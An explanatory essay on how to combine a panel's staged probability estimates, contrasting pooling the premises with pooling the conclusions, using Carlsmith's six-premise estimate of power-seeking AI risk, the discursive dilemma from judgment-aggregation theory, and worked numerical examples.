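# Combining a group's step-by-step estimates of AI risk: pooling the premises or pooling the conclusions

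## Two ways to combine a panel's estimates

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by splitting the path to it into stages. They give each stage a probability, assuming every earlier stage has happened, and multiply these probabilities together. Some researchers have applied this method to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. When a panel uses it, each member produces a separate final estimate, and anyone who wants a single figure for the group must decide how to combine them.

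Suppose that Ana and Ben are estimating the chance of an accident that requires two failures. Ana gives the first failure an 80% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first has happened. Ben's figures are 20% and 10%. They could average their estimates for each stage, which gives 50% and 35%, and multiply those averages to get 17.5%. Or each could multiply their own two estimates, which gives 48% for Ana and 2% for Ben, and they could then average the results to get 25%. Both calculations are valid and use the same four estimates and the same kind of average, yet one result is more than 40% higher than the other. With more stages, one can be several times the other.

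### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Several panels have filled in the staged estimate from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The report sets out six premises. If all six are true, AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and this will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the argument but calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of it. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's.

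| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's figure, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
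| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The "relevant" systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to represent the effects of gaining power.

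Each figure is a judgement that Carlsmith supports with a few sentences of reasons. He gives the incentives premise 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want from AI. The remaining 20% covers a world where collections of specialised, non-planning systems do those tasks instead. He gives the power-seeking premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He puts only 40% on the next stage, the disempowerment of everyone, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of it.

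The product is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could occur without all six premises being true, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so a panel could include his revised view only by using the total.

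The model dates from April 2021, and AI capabilities have advanced a lot since then. The report's reviewers and a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) later gave their own figures for the same premises. All these figures are good data on how aggregation works, but they are out of date as estimates of present risk.

### Why the multiplication does not assume independence

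A common worry about such products is that the stages are plainly related, so that multiplying them must be wrong. The worry would be right if the figures were ordinary probabilities. They are conditional ones. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and repeating that step for a longer list gives the chain rule:

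P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(A₆ | A₁ and … and A₅)

This identity holds for any events, however closely one depends on another. Independence is the special case in which P(B | A) equals P(B), so learning that A occurred doesn't change the probability of B.

Carlsmith's own numbers illustrate the difference. In an appendix he shortens the argument to three stages: possibility at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35%, and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale at 20%, which again comes to about 5%. Alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer supposes strong incentives, and he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without them. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80%, so his figures imply a 15% probability of alignment difficulty without them, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15%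 = 35%. The gap between 40% and 15% shows that the two premises are strongly dependent. The chain rule accounts for this by using the 40%, so the probability of both premises, given that the systems are possible, is 80% × 40% = 32%. Multiplying 80% by 35% would have treated the premises as independent and produced 28%.

The arithmetic is therefore sound as long as people answer the conditional question, but Carlsmith warns that it can be hard to imagine fully that all the earlier premises have come true. Critics also charge that long lists of stages bias totals downward. The wording of the premises also matters. Thorstad restates the six as unconditional claims, which suits a philosophical examination of the argument but means that people can't simply multiply the six probabilities.

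### The two routes

Each step of such an argument is a premise, or stage, and a person's bottom line is their probability for the final outcome. A person can reach a bottom line by multiplying their probabilities for the stages or by judging the outcome directly.

Premise-based aggregation pools the group's probabilities for each stage and then multiplies the pooled figures. Conclusion-based aggregation pools the members' bottom lines and leaves the stages unpooled. If F stands for whatever formula does the pooling, and Ana's and Ben's stage figures are a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, the two routes are

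- premise-based: F(a₁, b₁) × F(a₂, b₂)
- conclusion-based: F(a₁ × a₂, b₁ × b₂)

The order of pooling and multiplying is the only thing that differs.

Dietrich and List (2017) formally defined the premise-based route in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. A group chooses certain events as basic and sets the collective probability of each using only the members' probabilities for that event. These results then constrain the probabilities of all other events. In their example, "rain and heat", the group first pools its probabilities for rain and for heat separately. It then calculates the probability of both using an estimate of how strongly rain and heat are correlated, which it may also obtain by pooling. In a staged estimate of AI risk, the conditional probabilities take the place of that correlation estimate, because each is the probability of a stage given that the earlier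 ones have happened.

Which events are basic is partly a matter of interpretation, and Dietrich and List concede that no purely formal test settles it. Carlsmith defends his six premises by saying that they divide his uncertainty into "chunks" that feel roughly right. The choice affects only the premise-based route. If Ana and Ben had treated their accident as a single stage, both routes would have given 25%. Splitting the same opinions into two stages lowered the premise-based figure to 17.5% and left the conclusion-based figure at 25%.

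### Four pooling rules

Both methods need a pooling rule, a formula that turns several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew describe three epidemiologists who estimate the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030. Anya says 20%, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. These figures can illustrate all four commonly used rules.

The linear pool is the arithmetic average, here (20 + 60 + 70) / 3 = 50%. The estimates can also be weighted. If Anya's counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the result is 42.5%. The median is the middle estimate, 60%, and it would still be 60% if Anya changed her 20% to 1%. This stability is the median's main appeal, but it is a drawback if Anya knows something the others don't.

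The geometric mean of the three probabilities is the cube root of their product. Here the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084, and its cube root is 0.438, or 43.8%. The three probabilities that polio will not be eradicated are 80%, 40% and 30%, and their geometric mean is 45.8%. The two results add up to only 89.6%, although one of the two outcomes must occur. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, therefore insist on normalising, or dividing each result by their sum. They add that the geometric pool makes sense only relative to a stated list of mutually exclusive outcomes.

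The geometric mean of odds also avoids the problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three answers become 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.956, which converts back to a probability of 0.956 / 1.956, or 48.9%. Normalising the geometric mean of probabilities (43.8 / 89.6) gives the same result, because the two rules are equivalent for a yes-or-no event. The unnormalised geometric mean of probabilities is a different rule. The equivalence came up in the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts* after a participant had treated the two as competing methods.

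The averages are fairly close for mid-range probabilities like these. They differ more when some answers are very small, as answers about catastrophe often are. For two experts at 1% and 10%, the linear pool is 5.5% and both geometric means are about 3.2%. If one panel member answers 0% and nobody answers 100%, both geometric means are zero, whatever the others answer.

The choice of rule is separate from the choice of route, but the rule can change which route gives the higher estimate. With the geometric mean of odds instead of the linear pool, Ana and Ben's stage figures become 50% and 29%, for a premise-based total of 14.5%, and their bottom lines pool to 12.1%. The premise-based total is now the higher of the two, though it was the lower under the linear pool.

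### What the figure is for

Elkin and Pettigrew hold that no pooling strategy suits every occasion, and they list several purposes a pooled opinion might serve: summarising expert views for a policymaker, checking a group's record over time, revising one's own opinion, and deciding on behalf of the group. When an estimate is made in steps, the purpose affects whether to pool the premises or the conclusions, as well as which pooling rule to use.

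Someone who wants a figure to bet on cares about the stages only so far as they improve the forecast of the final outcome. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one at 1% and one at 10%. If a reader thinks either expert is equally likely to have the right probability, ordinary probability theory gives half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The same reasoning applied to Ana and Ben gives 25%, the conclusion-based figure, but it assumes that one of them is right at both stages. A bettor might instead think that Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right at each stage, regardless of who is right at the other. There are then four equally likely combinations, with products of 48%, 8%, 12% and 2%, and their average is 17.5%, the premise-based figure. So even for a bet, the choice of method depends on whether someone who is right at one stage is more likely to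 be right at the next.

What evidence the members have, and how much of it they share, also matters to a bettor. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider climate experts who all put an event at 90%, each because separate private evidence raised their estimate from a much lower starting point. The group should then be above 90%, because its combined evidence is stronger than any one member's. Two experts who both started at 50%, for example, would together reach about 99%. None of the four rules can give that result, because each stays within the range of the members' answers. A panel that has read the same report and argued over the same public evidence has much less private information to combine, so averaging is easier to defend.

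A summary of opinion has a different purpose, which is to represent the members fairly. Each member may keep their own view and accept the pooled one only when speaking for the group. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible on these procedural grounds, though not as a way of tracking the evidence. If a policymaker asks how worried the panel is, the natural answer is an average or median of the members' final estimates. But if a committee has to publish its reasons, pooling this way can leave it with figures that don't fit together. Suppose Ana and Ben announce pooled estimates of 50% and 35% for the stages and 25% for the outcome. A reader who multiplies the stages will get 17.5% and ask where the rest came from. Premise-based aggregation avoids this discrepancy, and one of Dietrich and List's arguments for it is that a group acting as a single rational agent should reason from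 its premises to its conclusion.

Some groups mainly want to know where they disagree, and a single total leaves out information they need. Carlsmith gave numbers largely for the sake of "productive disagreement", which requires seeing the estimate for each stage. Two people may both put the risk at 5%, one because she gives the first stage 10% and the second 50%, the other because he gives the first 50% and the second 10%. They agree on the total but would look to different stages for reassurance, so a summary of their disagreement has to show both stages and the spread of answers at each.

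## The discursive dilemma, with votes and with probabilities

The choice between pooling premises and pooling conclusions also arises when people vote yes or no. Legal scholars began to analyse that version in the 1980s, and philosophers took it up around 2000. Many of the arguments for each method come from their work.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges disagree as follows.

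| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant loses if the judges vote on each issue and then apply the law to the results, but wins by two votes to one if they vote directly on liability. This happens even though no judge has reasoned badly, because the two issues have different majorities. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract, Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach, and only Judge 1 belongs to both.

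The example comes from *The One and the Many* (1993), by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. They called the problem the doctrinal paradox because legal doctrine determines which issues settle the case. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they had already argued that a court is consistent from case to case if each of its judges is, but that coherence does not carry over from judges to court as simply. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, credits early versions of similar puzzles to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

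Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges decide case by case which method to use, through a "metavote". The judges first discuss such things as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, and then they vote.

### From courts to a general theorem

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argued that the problem can affect any group that bases its joint decisions on reasons, not just courts, and so renamed it the discursive dilemma. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces two options, each with a drawback. Pooling conclusions may lead it to reject something that its own premises imply, while pooling premises may lead it to adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject.

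A group that votes on each premise may adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has a two-to-one majority, so pooling the premises commits the group to making it.

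Such conflicts can be common. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List considers a large group whose members each accept each of two premises with the same probability, independently of one another. If that probability is between 50% and about 71%, the two routes almost certainly disagree. A majority will accept each premise, but fewer than half of the members will accept both, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The upper limit rises to 84% with four premises, and by the same formula to 89% with six, the number in Carlsmith's model. Conflict becomes unlikely if there is one premise that each member will probably reject.

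List and Pettit also asked whether some rule other than majority voting would solve the problem. They proved that none can if it has to meet a few conditions that look modest. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions already accepted). The group's judgments must meet the same standards, and the procedure that produces them must satisfy three conditions:

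- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments that meet these standards.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members trade opinions with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

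No procedure satisfies all of these requirements. The contract case shows why for three people. The statements "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each have exactly two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach. It must then accept that there was a contract, which is one of the statements it rejected. The argument does not assume majority voting, so a two-thirds rule or a unanimity rule fails too. List and Pettit extend the proof to groups of any size.

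Each method escapes the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. Premise-based voting drops systematicity, because the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. Conclusion-based voting drops completeness, because it leaves the premises undecided (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*). A group can also avoid the problem if its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the middle member's opinions. The three judges cannot be ordered this way.

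When propositions are logically connected in certain ways, a group that pools its premises and also adopts any conclusion its members all hold must leave all the power with one person or a small set of people. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (2010) identifies those connections.

### Arguments for each route

Pettit favours reasoning as a group where practicable. He starts from the political ideal that people should be able to challenge the decisions that bind them, which requires that they have access to the reasons and that the group answer to them. Suppose the employees need only decide whether the danger is serious and the measure effective, and their opinions follow the judges' pattern. If they vote directly on the pay sacrifice, they refuse it. A colleague who asks why will learn that most of them think the danger serious and most think the measure effective. Pettit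 calls such a group "unconversable". Its decision depends partly on how many members accept both premises, and that number is not a reason that a colleague could argue against.

A group cannot avoid the difficulty by never voting on reasons, because its past decisions act as premises. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending, and separate majority votes could leave it with an inconsistent programme. To stay consistent over time, it must sometimes let earlier judgments override a new vote, or revise one of those judgments. Pettit allows for both. A practical argument for voting on reasons is that members who vote only on a conclusion can hide a prejudice more easily, or stop thinking once they have rejected a single premise.

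Strict premise-based voting can give results that are hard to accept. Suppose a defendant should have a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the complaint about the evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. A majority rejects each ground, so premise-based voting denies the retrial, although two of the three judges favor it. Pettit agrees that this result is implausible and suggests that the judges could revise one of the premise votes or treat the two grounds as a single question. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on how the group divides the issue, as the result of a staged estimate does.

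One argument for pooling the conclusions is that a vote on the premises can override what most members conclude. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three policymakers considering a radical cut in car emissions. They agree that the cut makes sense only if present technology would lead to disastrous warming and no new technology would prevent it. Two of the three conclude that the cut is unnecessary, one because she expects no such warming and the other because he expects new technology to prevent it. A vote on the premises would impose the cut anyway. Kornhauser and Sager doubt that democratic fairness could support this as a general rule. They add that people may have grounds for their conclusion that the listed premises leave out, such as an instinct built on experience. When all the judgments are factual, they see no reason in principle to prefer those on the premises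 to those on the conclusion.

List gives a further defence, which he calls the minimal liberal account. A group often needs to agree only on what to do. For example, legislators may all want to protect a natural habitat, some for scientific reasons and others for religious or economic ones. Asking them to vote on the reasons could divide them without changing anything in practice.

Pettit's argument is about accountability, so it is strongest for a standing committee that publishes its reasons and will have to apply them again, and much weaker for a panel that fills in one survey and disbands. The argument from members' verdicts carries over more directly to forecasting, since a forecaster's conclusion is a judgment about the event readers want to know about. Neither argument settles whether pooling the premises or pooling the conclusions is more accurate, which other theorems address.

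### Replacing votes with probabilities

List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside as a separate problem. In their framework, a person either accepts a proposition or doesn't. Forecasters give probabilities, which changes the dilemma considerably. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are each estimating the chance that two premises are both true. Each regards the premises as independent, so each can multiply their probabilities for the two premises.

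| | First premise | Second premise | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Eli | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Fay | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 33% |

The pooled premises multiply to 40%, which is the premise-based result. The conclusion-based result is 33%.

If the three had to say yes to anything above 50% and no to anything below it, their answers would match the judges', and voting on the premises would give the opposite verdict from voting on the conclusion. With averaged probabilities, both routes put the conclusion below 50%. The reversal came from rounding the premises' probabilities before combining them. A vote turns 63% into a yes, which discards the 37% doubt about each premise, and a yes to both premises implies a yes to the conclusion.

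Rounding can cause the same trouble for one person. Someone who is 70% sure of each of two independent premises would vote for both, but should be only 49% sure that both are true. Kornhauser and Sager use this in their emissions example. If the one policymaker who supports the cut has only modest confidence in each of the judgments behind it, she should oppose it too. All three policymakers then vote against the cut, even though two of the three still accept each premise for it.

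Probabilities also remove the logical contradiction. Judges contradict themselves if they declare that there was a contract and that there was a breach, but that there were not both. A group can announce 63% for each premise and 33% for both without contradiction, because two events that each have a 63% chance can both occur with any probability from about 27% to 63%. But the 33% does imply that the premises are connected. If the first is true, the probability of the second falls from 63% to 33 / 63.3, or 52%. Dana, Eli and Fay all believe the premises are independent, so averaging their opinions has introduced a dependence that none of them accepts.

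Rounding does not explain the seven-point gap between 40% and 33%. The judges' votes produce a similar gap if a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%. The premises then average 67% each and multiply to 44%, while the conclusion averages 33%.

The gap arises because premise-based aggregation also combines figures from different people. If each person's figure for the first premise is multiplied by each person's figure for the second, the average of the nine products equals the premise-based result. Four of the nine pairings combine 90% with 90%, although only Dana holds that combination. One of these four joins Eli's confidence about the first premise to Fay's confidence about the second, and leaves out the doubts that led both of them to 9%. Conclusion-based aggregation uses only the three pairs of figures that somebody holds.

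In this group, members who give high figures on one premise tend to give low figures on the other, and the premise-based result is higher than the conclusion-based one. In the earlier example, Ana gave a higher figure than Ben at both stages, and the premise-based result was lower. A general formula shows exactly how the size and direction of the gap depend on the way members' figures for different premises vary together.

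Suppose Eli and Fay now swap their answers on the second premise, so that Eli gives 90% for both premises and Fay gives 10% for both. The premise averages do not change, so the premise-based result is still 40%. The bottom lines become 81%, 81% and 1%, and their average rises to 54%. The group would see no conflict in yes-or-no votes, because the same two people accept both premises and the conclusion. Voting can therefore hide a difference between the routes as well as exaggerate one. If the group had to act on anything above 50%, the two routes would now lead to opposite decisions.

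The result also depends on which average the group uses. With the original figures, the median is 90% for each premise, which gives a premise-based result of 81%, while the median for the conclusion is 9%. In a group with an odd number of members, the median is above 50% exactly when a majority of the members' estimates are, so it behaves much like a majority vote. A panel that reports medians can therefore get the full reversal even though all its members answered in probabilities.

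Adding premises can also widen the gap. If the three employees gave probabilities of 90% and 10% instead of answering yes and no, each would put the chance that all three premises are true at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The average for each premise would again be 63%, and multiplying the three averages gives 25%. Premise-based aggregation therefore gives a figure about three times as high as the one all three employees agree on.

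## How disagreement that runs across stages changes the result

When Eli and Fay swapped their answers on the second premise, the average for each premise stayed at 63%, but the average bottom line rose from 33% to 54%. The premise averages don't depend on which answers came from the same person. Under the linear pool, the only other number needed to calculate the average bottom line is the covariance across members, which measures whether people who give high figures at one stage also give high figures at another.

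### The gap as a covariance

Suppose each member of a panel gives a figure x for the first stage and a figure y for the second. Let X and Y be the panel's averages, and write each member's answers as the average plus a deviation, so that x = X + d and y = Y + e. The member's bottom line is then

x × y = (X + d) × (Y + e) = XY + Xe + Yd + de

Now average this over the panel. XY is the same for everyone. Deviations from an average always cancel out, so d and e each average zero and the two middle terms vanish. That leaves

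average of (x × y) = X × Y + average of (d × e)

The left-hand side is the conclusion-based result, X × Y is the premise-based result, and the last term is the covariance. The identity also holds for a weighted panel, as long as every average uses the same weights.

Ana's figures are 30 points above the average at the first stage and 25 points above it at the second, and Ben's are below it by the same amounts. Each person's deviations multiply to 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 17.5% and 25%. In the other panel, the deviations multiply to +7 points for Dana and −14 points each for Eli and Fay. The average of these products, the covariance, is −7 points, which lowers 40% to 33%. After the swap, the covariance is +14 points, which raises 40% to 54%.

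A member raises the covariance if their estimates are above average at both stages or below average at both, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. So when a panel is split between people who worry about every stage and people who worry about none, pooling their conclusions gives a higher risk estimate than pooling their estimates for each stage. When each member worries about a different stage, pooling the stage estimates usually gives the higher result.

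The covariance can also be calculated from pairs of members. Each pair contributes its difference at the first stage times its difference at the second, and the total is divided by the square of the number of members. Dana and Eli agree on the first premise, and Dana and Fay agree on the second, so those pairs contribute nothing. Only Eli and Fay differ on both, and 0.8 × −0.8 / 9 gives the −7 points again. If the members rank in the same order at both stages, no pair contributes a negative amount, so the covariance cannot be negative. The two routes give different results only if members disagree at both stages. If everyone gives the first stage 70%, the two routes give the same result, however far apart the second-stage answers are.

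All of this concerns people's answers and not the events themselves, which Dana, Eli and Fay all regard as independent.

### Why more stages widen the gap

For a longer argument, the same identity applies one stage at a time, with x as each member's running product so far and y as their estimate for the next stage. The new average running product is the average of x times the average of y, plus the covariance of x and y. Any gap between the average running product and the product of the stage averages carries forward into every later product, and each new stage can add to it.

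Mild disagreement can add up to a large gap when it runs across many stages. Suppose one person gives 60% at every stage and another gives 40%. With two stages, the premise-based result is 25% and the conclusion-based result is 26%, which is only 4% higher in relative terms. With six stages, the results are 1.6% and 2.5%, a relative difference of 62%. Six stages form fifteen pairs, and each pair contributes about 4%, which accounts for 60 of the 62 percentage points. The rest comes from terms that involve four or six stages at once.

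Because of those higher terms, the two routes can give different results even when the covariance between every pair of stages is zero. In a panel of four people estimating three stages, one person might give 90% at every stage, while each of the others gives 90% at a different stage and 10% at the other two. The average is then 50% at every stage, and the covariance between any two stages is zero. Multiplying the stage averages gives 12.5%, but the four people's final estimates (one of 72.9% and three of 0.9%) average 18.9%. Calculating both results is therefore a better check on whether the routes agree than a table of pairwise correlations.

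Covariance between stages can raise the conclusion-based result above the premise-based one by many more percentage points than it can lower it. Nobody's product can be higher than their lowest stage estimate, so the average of these products cannot exceed the lowest stage average. If six stages each average 50%, the premise-based result is 1.6%, but the conclusion-based result could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on who gave which answers. Negative covariance can therefore lower the result by less than two points, while positive covariance can raise it by as much as 48.

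### Aida and Bjorn

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates built thousands of synthetic estimates from survey answers to a version of Carlsmith's premises. Each multiplies one randomly chosen respondent's figure for the first stage by another randomly chosen figure for the second, and so on. In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that this assumes a person's answers at different stages are unrelated, and gave the example of two equally trusted forecasters. Aida gives 10% at each of six stages, and Bjorn gives 99% at each.

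Aida's final estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the linear pool of their final estimates is 47%. Their estimates average 54.5% at each stage, and multiplying those six averages gives 2.6%, about one-eighteenth of the 47%.

The factor of eighteen arises because the two methods weight combinations of the forecasters' figures differently. If a coin toss decides whose figure to use at each stage, there are 64 equally likely sequences, and their products average 2.6%. In 50 of them, each forecaster supplies between two and four of the six figures, and the product is below 1%. More than half of the 2.6% comes from the single sequence in which Bjorn supplies all six. Pooling the conclusions instead of the stages raises that sequence's weight from 1/64 to 1/2.

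Some risk modellers deliberately avoid mixing figures from different people. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They divide each attack into steps, ask for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, and multiply. On each run, their simulation picks an expert at random and takes every figure in the model from that expert. The average over many runs is therefore a linear pool of the experts' final estimates. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they chose this design because an expert's estimates for different parts of a model are correlated.

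These models also multiply by the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack. The covariance identity applies to these quantities too, because it holds for any numbers. The nine human experts who filled in one of the models disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so mixing their answers could move the total further than in a model made only of probabilities.

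The commenter on the Bates essay, however, compared 47% with 0.4% rather than 2.6%, and presented 0.4% as the result of either taking a geometric mean or breaking the estimate into stages. Whether to pool linearly or geometrically is a separate choice from whether to break the estimate into stages, and the four combinations give different results.

| Pooling rule | Pool the six stages, then multiply | Pool the bottom lines |
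|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.6% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds applied to Aida's and Bjorn's final estimates, without pooling the stages. The comment describes it as a world in which each of them is right about two to four of the stages, but that description fits the 2.6%. Pooling the odds stage by stage gives 21%, more than fifty times the comment's figure.

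Pooling the premises therefore gives a much lower result than pooling the conclusions under the linear rule, but a much higher one under the geometric mean of odds. The order reverses because a geometric mean of odds is pulled towards the more extreme answer. At a single stage, Aida's 10% means odds of 9 to 1 against, and Bjorn's 99% means 99 to 1 in favour. His answer is more extreme, so the pooled figure is 77%, and six of those multiply to 21%. For the conclusion, Aida's odds are a million to one against and Bjorn's are only 16 to 1 in favour, so the pooled figure is close to hers. We can use positive covariance to predict which route gives the higher result only if the pooling rule is linear.

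### Merging and splitting the stages

Aida and Bjorn could just as well have answered a shorter questionnaire that merged the six stages into three by combining neighbouring pairs. Aida would then give each new stage 1% and Bjorn would give each 98%. Their views and their final estimates would be the same as before, but the pooled stages would multiply to a different number.

| Number of stages | Aida, at each stage | Bjorn, at each stage | Linear pool, multiplied | Geometric mean of odds, multiplied |
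|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 99% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 3 | 1% | 98% | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 97% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 94% | 47% | 0.4% |

When two stages merge, each person multiplies their own two figures before pooling, so the result includes the covariance between those stages. If all the stages merge into one, no covariance is left out, and pooling the premises is the same as pooling the conclusions. Splitting stages has the opposite effect. If Aida and Bjorn divided each of the six stages into two equally likely steps, the linear result would fall from 2.6% to 0.6%. With ever finer splitting of this kind, it would approach 0.1%, the geometric mean of their two final estimates.

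Merging does not always raise the linear figure. It lowers it for Dana, Eli and Fay, whose covariance is negative.

Carlsmith's own total is about 5% in both his six-stage and his three-stage version. But a panel whose members were each as consistent as he is could still get quite different totals from the two versions by pooling their estimates for each stage.

This does not affect a linear pool of the members' conclusions, because a linear pool with fixed weights has a property that *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) calls the marginalization effect. The group gets the same result whether it pools its members' detailed opinions and then derives the answer to a simpler question, or has each member answer the simpler question first and then pools those answers. Whether the catastrophe at the end of a staged argument occurs is one such simpler question, so the number of steps each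 member used to reach an answer makes no difference.

The paper describes this as a weakness, because the detailed opinions can contain information about whom to believe. In its example, a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California telephones two professors of political science. He also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and intends to disregard anyone who gives that a positive probability. If he pooled only their answers about residence, he would lose this information. Similarly, someone might reach an ordinary-looking 5% through stage estimates that show they misread half the questions. This is a good reason to inspect the stage answers before deciding whose final estimates to pool, but a weak reason to let the number of stages affect the total.

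### Weighting each member by the chance of reaching the stage

Under the linear pool, the group can make the two routes give the same result by weighting each member's figure for stage two by the probability that member gave to stage one. The group weights the figures this way because stage two only matters if stage one has happened, and the members disagree about how likely that is.

Ana gave the first failure 80% and Ben gave it 20%, so at the second stage Ana's figure gets 80% of the weight and Ben's gets 20%. The pooled figure for the second stage is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Multiplying this by the pooled 50% for the first stage gives 25%, the same result as pooling the conclusions.

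This works for any number of stages. A member's probability of reaching a stage is their running product up to that point. Weighting the stage figures by those running products gives

pooled figure for a stage = average running product after the stage / average running product before it

When the group multiplies these fractions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the average running product after the last stage, which is the average bottom line. Here is the calculation for Aida and Bjorn.

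| Stage | Aida's weight | Bjorn's weight | Pooled figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% | 90.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 98.1% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.0% | 47.1% |

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Nobody has observed stage one, but every later estimate assumes that it happened. Aida gave it a 10% chance and Bjorn gave it 99%, so under that assumption their equal weights change to a ratio of 10 to 99, or 9% and 91%. By the third stage Aida has almost no influence. A member who gave stage one a probability of zero would have no influence from the second stage on. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn made the same point in reverse, arguing that if Bjorn turned out to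 be wrong about stage one, people should trust him less about the other five.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives a smaller example with nearly the same numbers. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance of a disease outbreak and that it would be mild. Bob is certain there is a severe one. A decision-maker who gives their opinions equal weight then learns that there is an outbreak. If she averages their opinions after each has updated on this, she gets a 50% chance that the outbreak is mild. If she averages their original opinions and then updates the average, she gets a 1 in 11 chance. The update in effect changes the weights to 1/11 for Alice, who thought an outbreak was unlikely, and 10/11 for Bob, who was certain of one.

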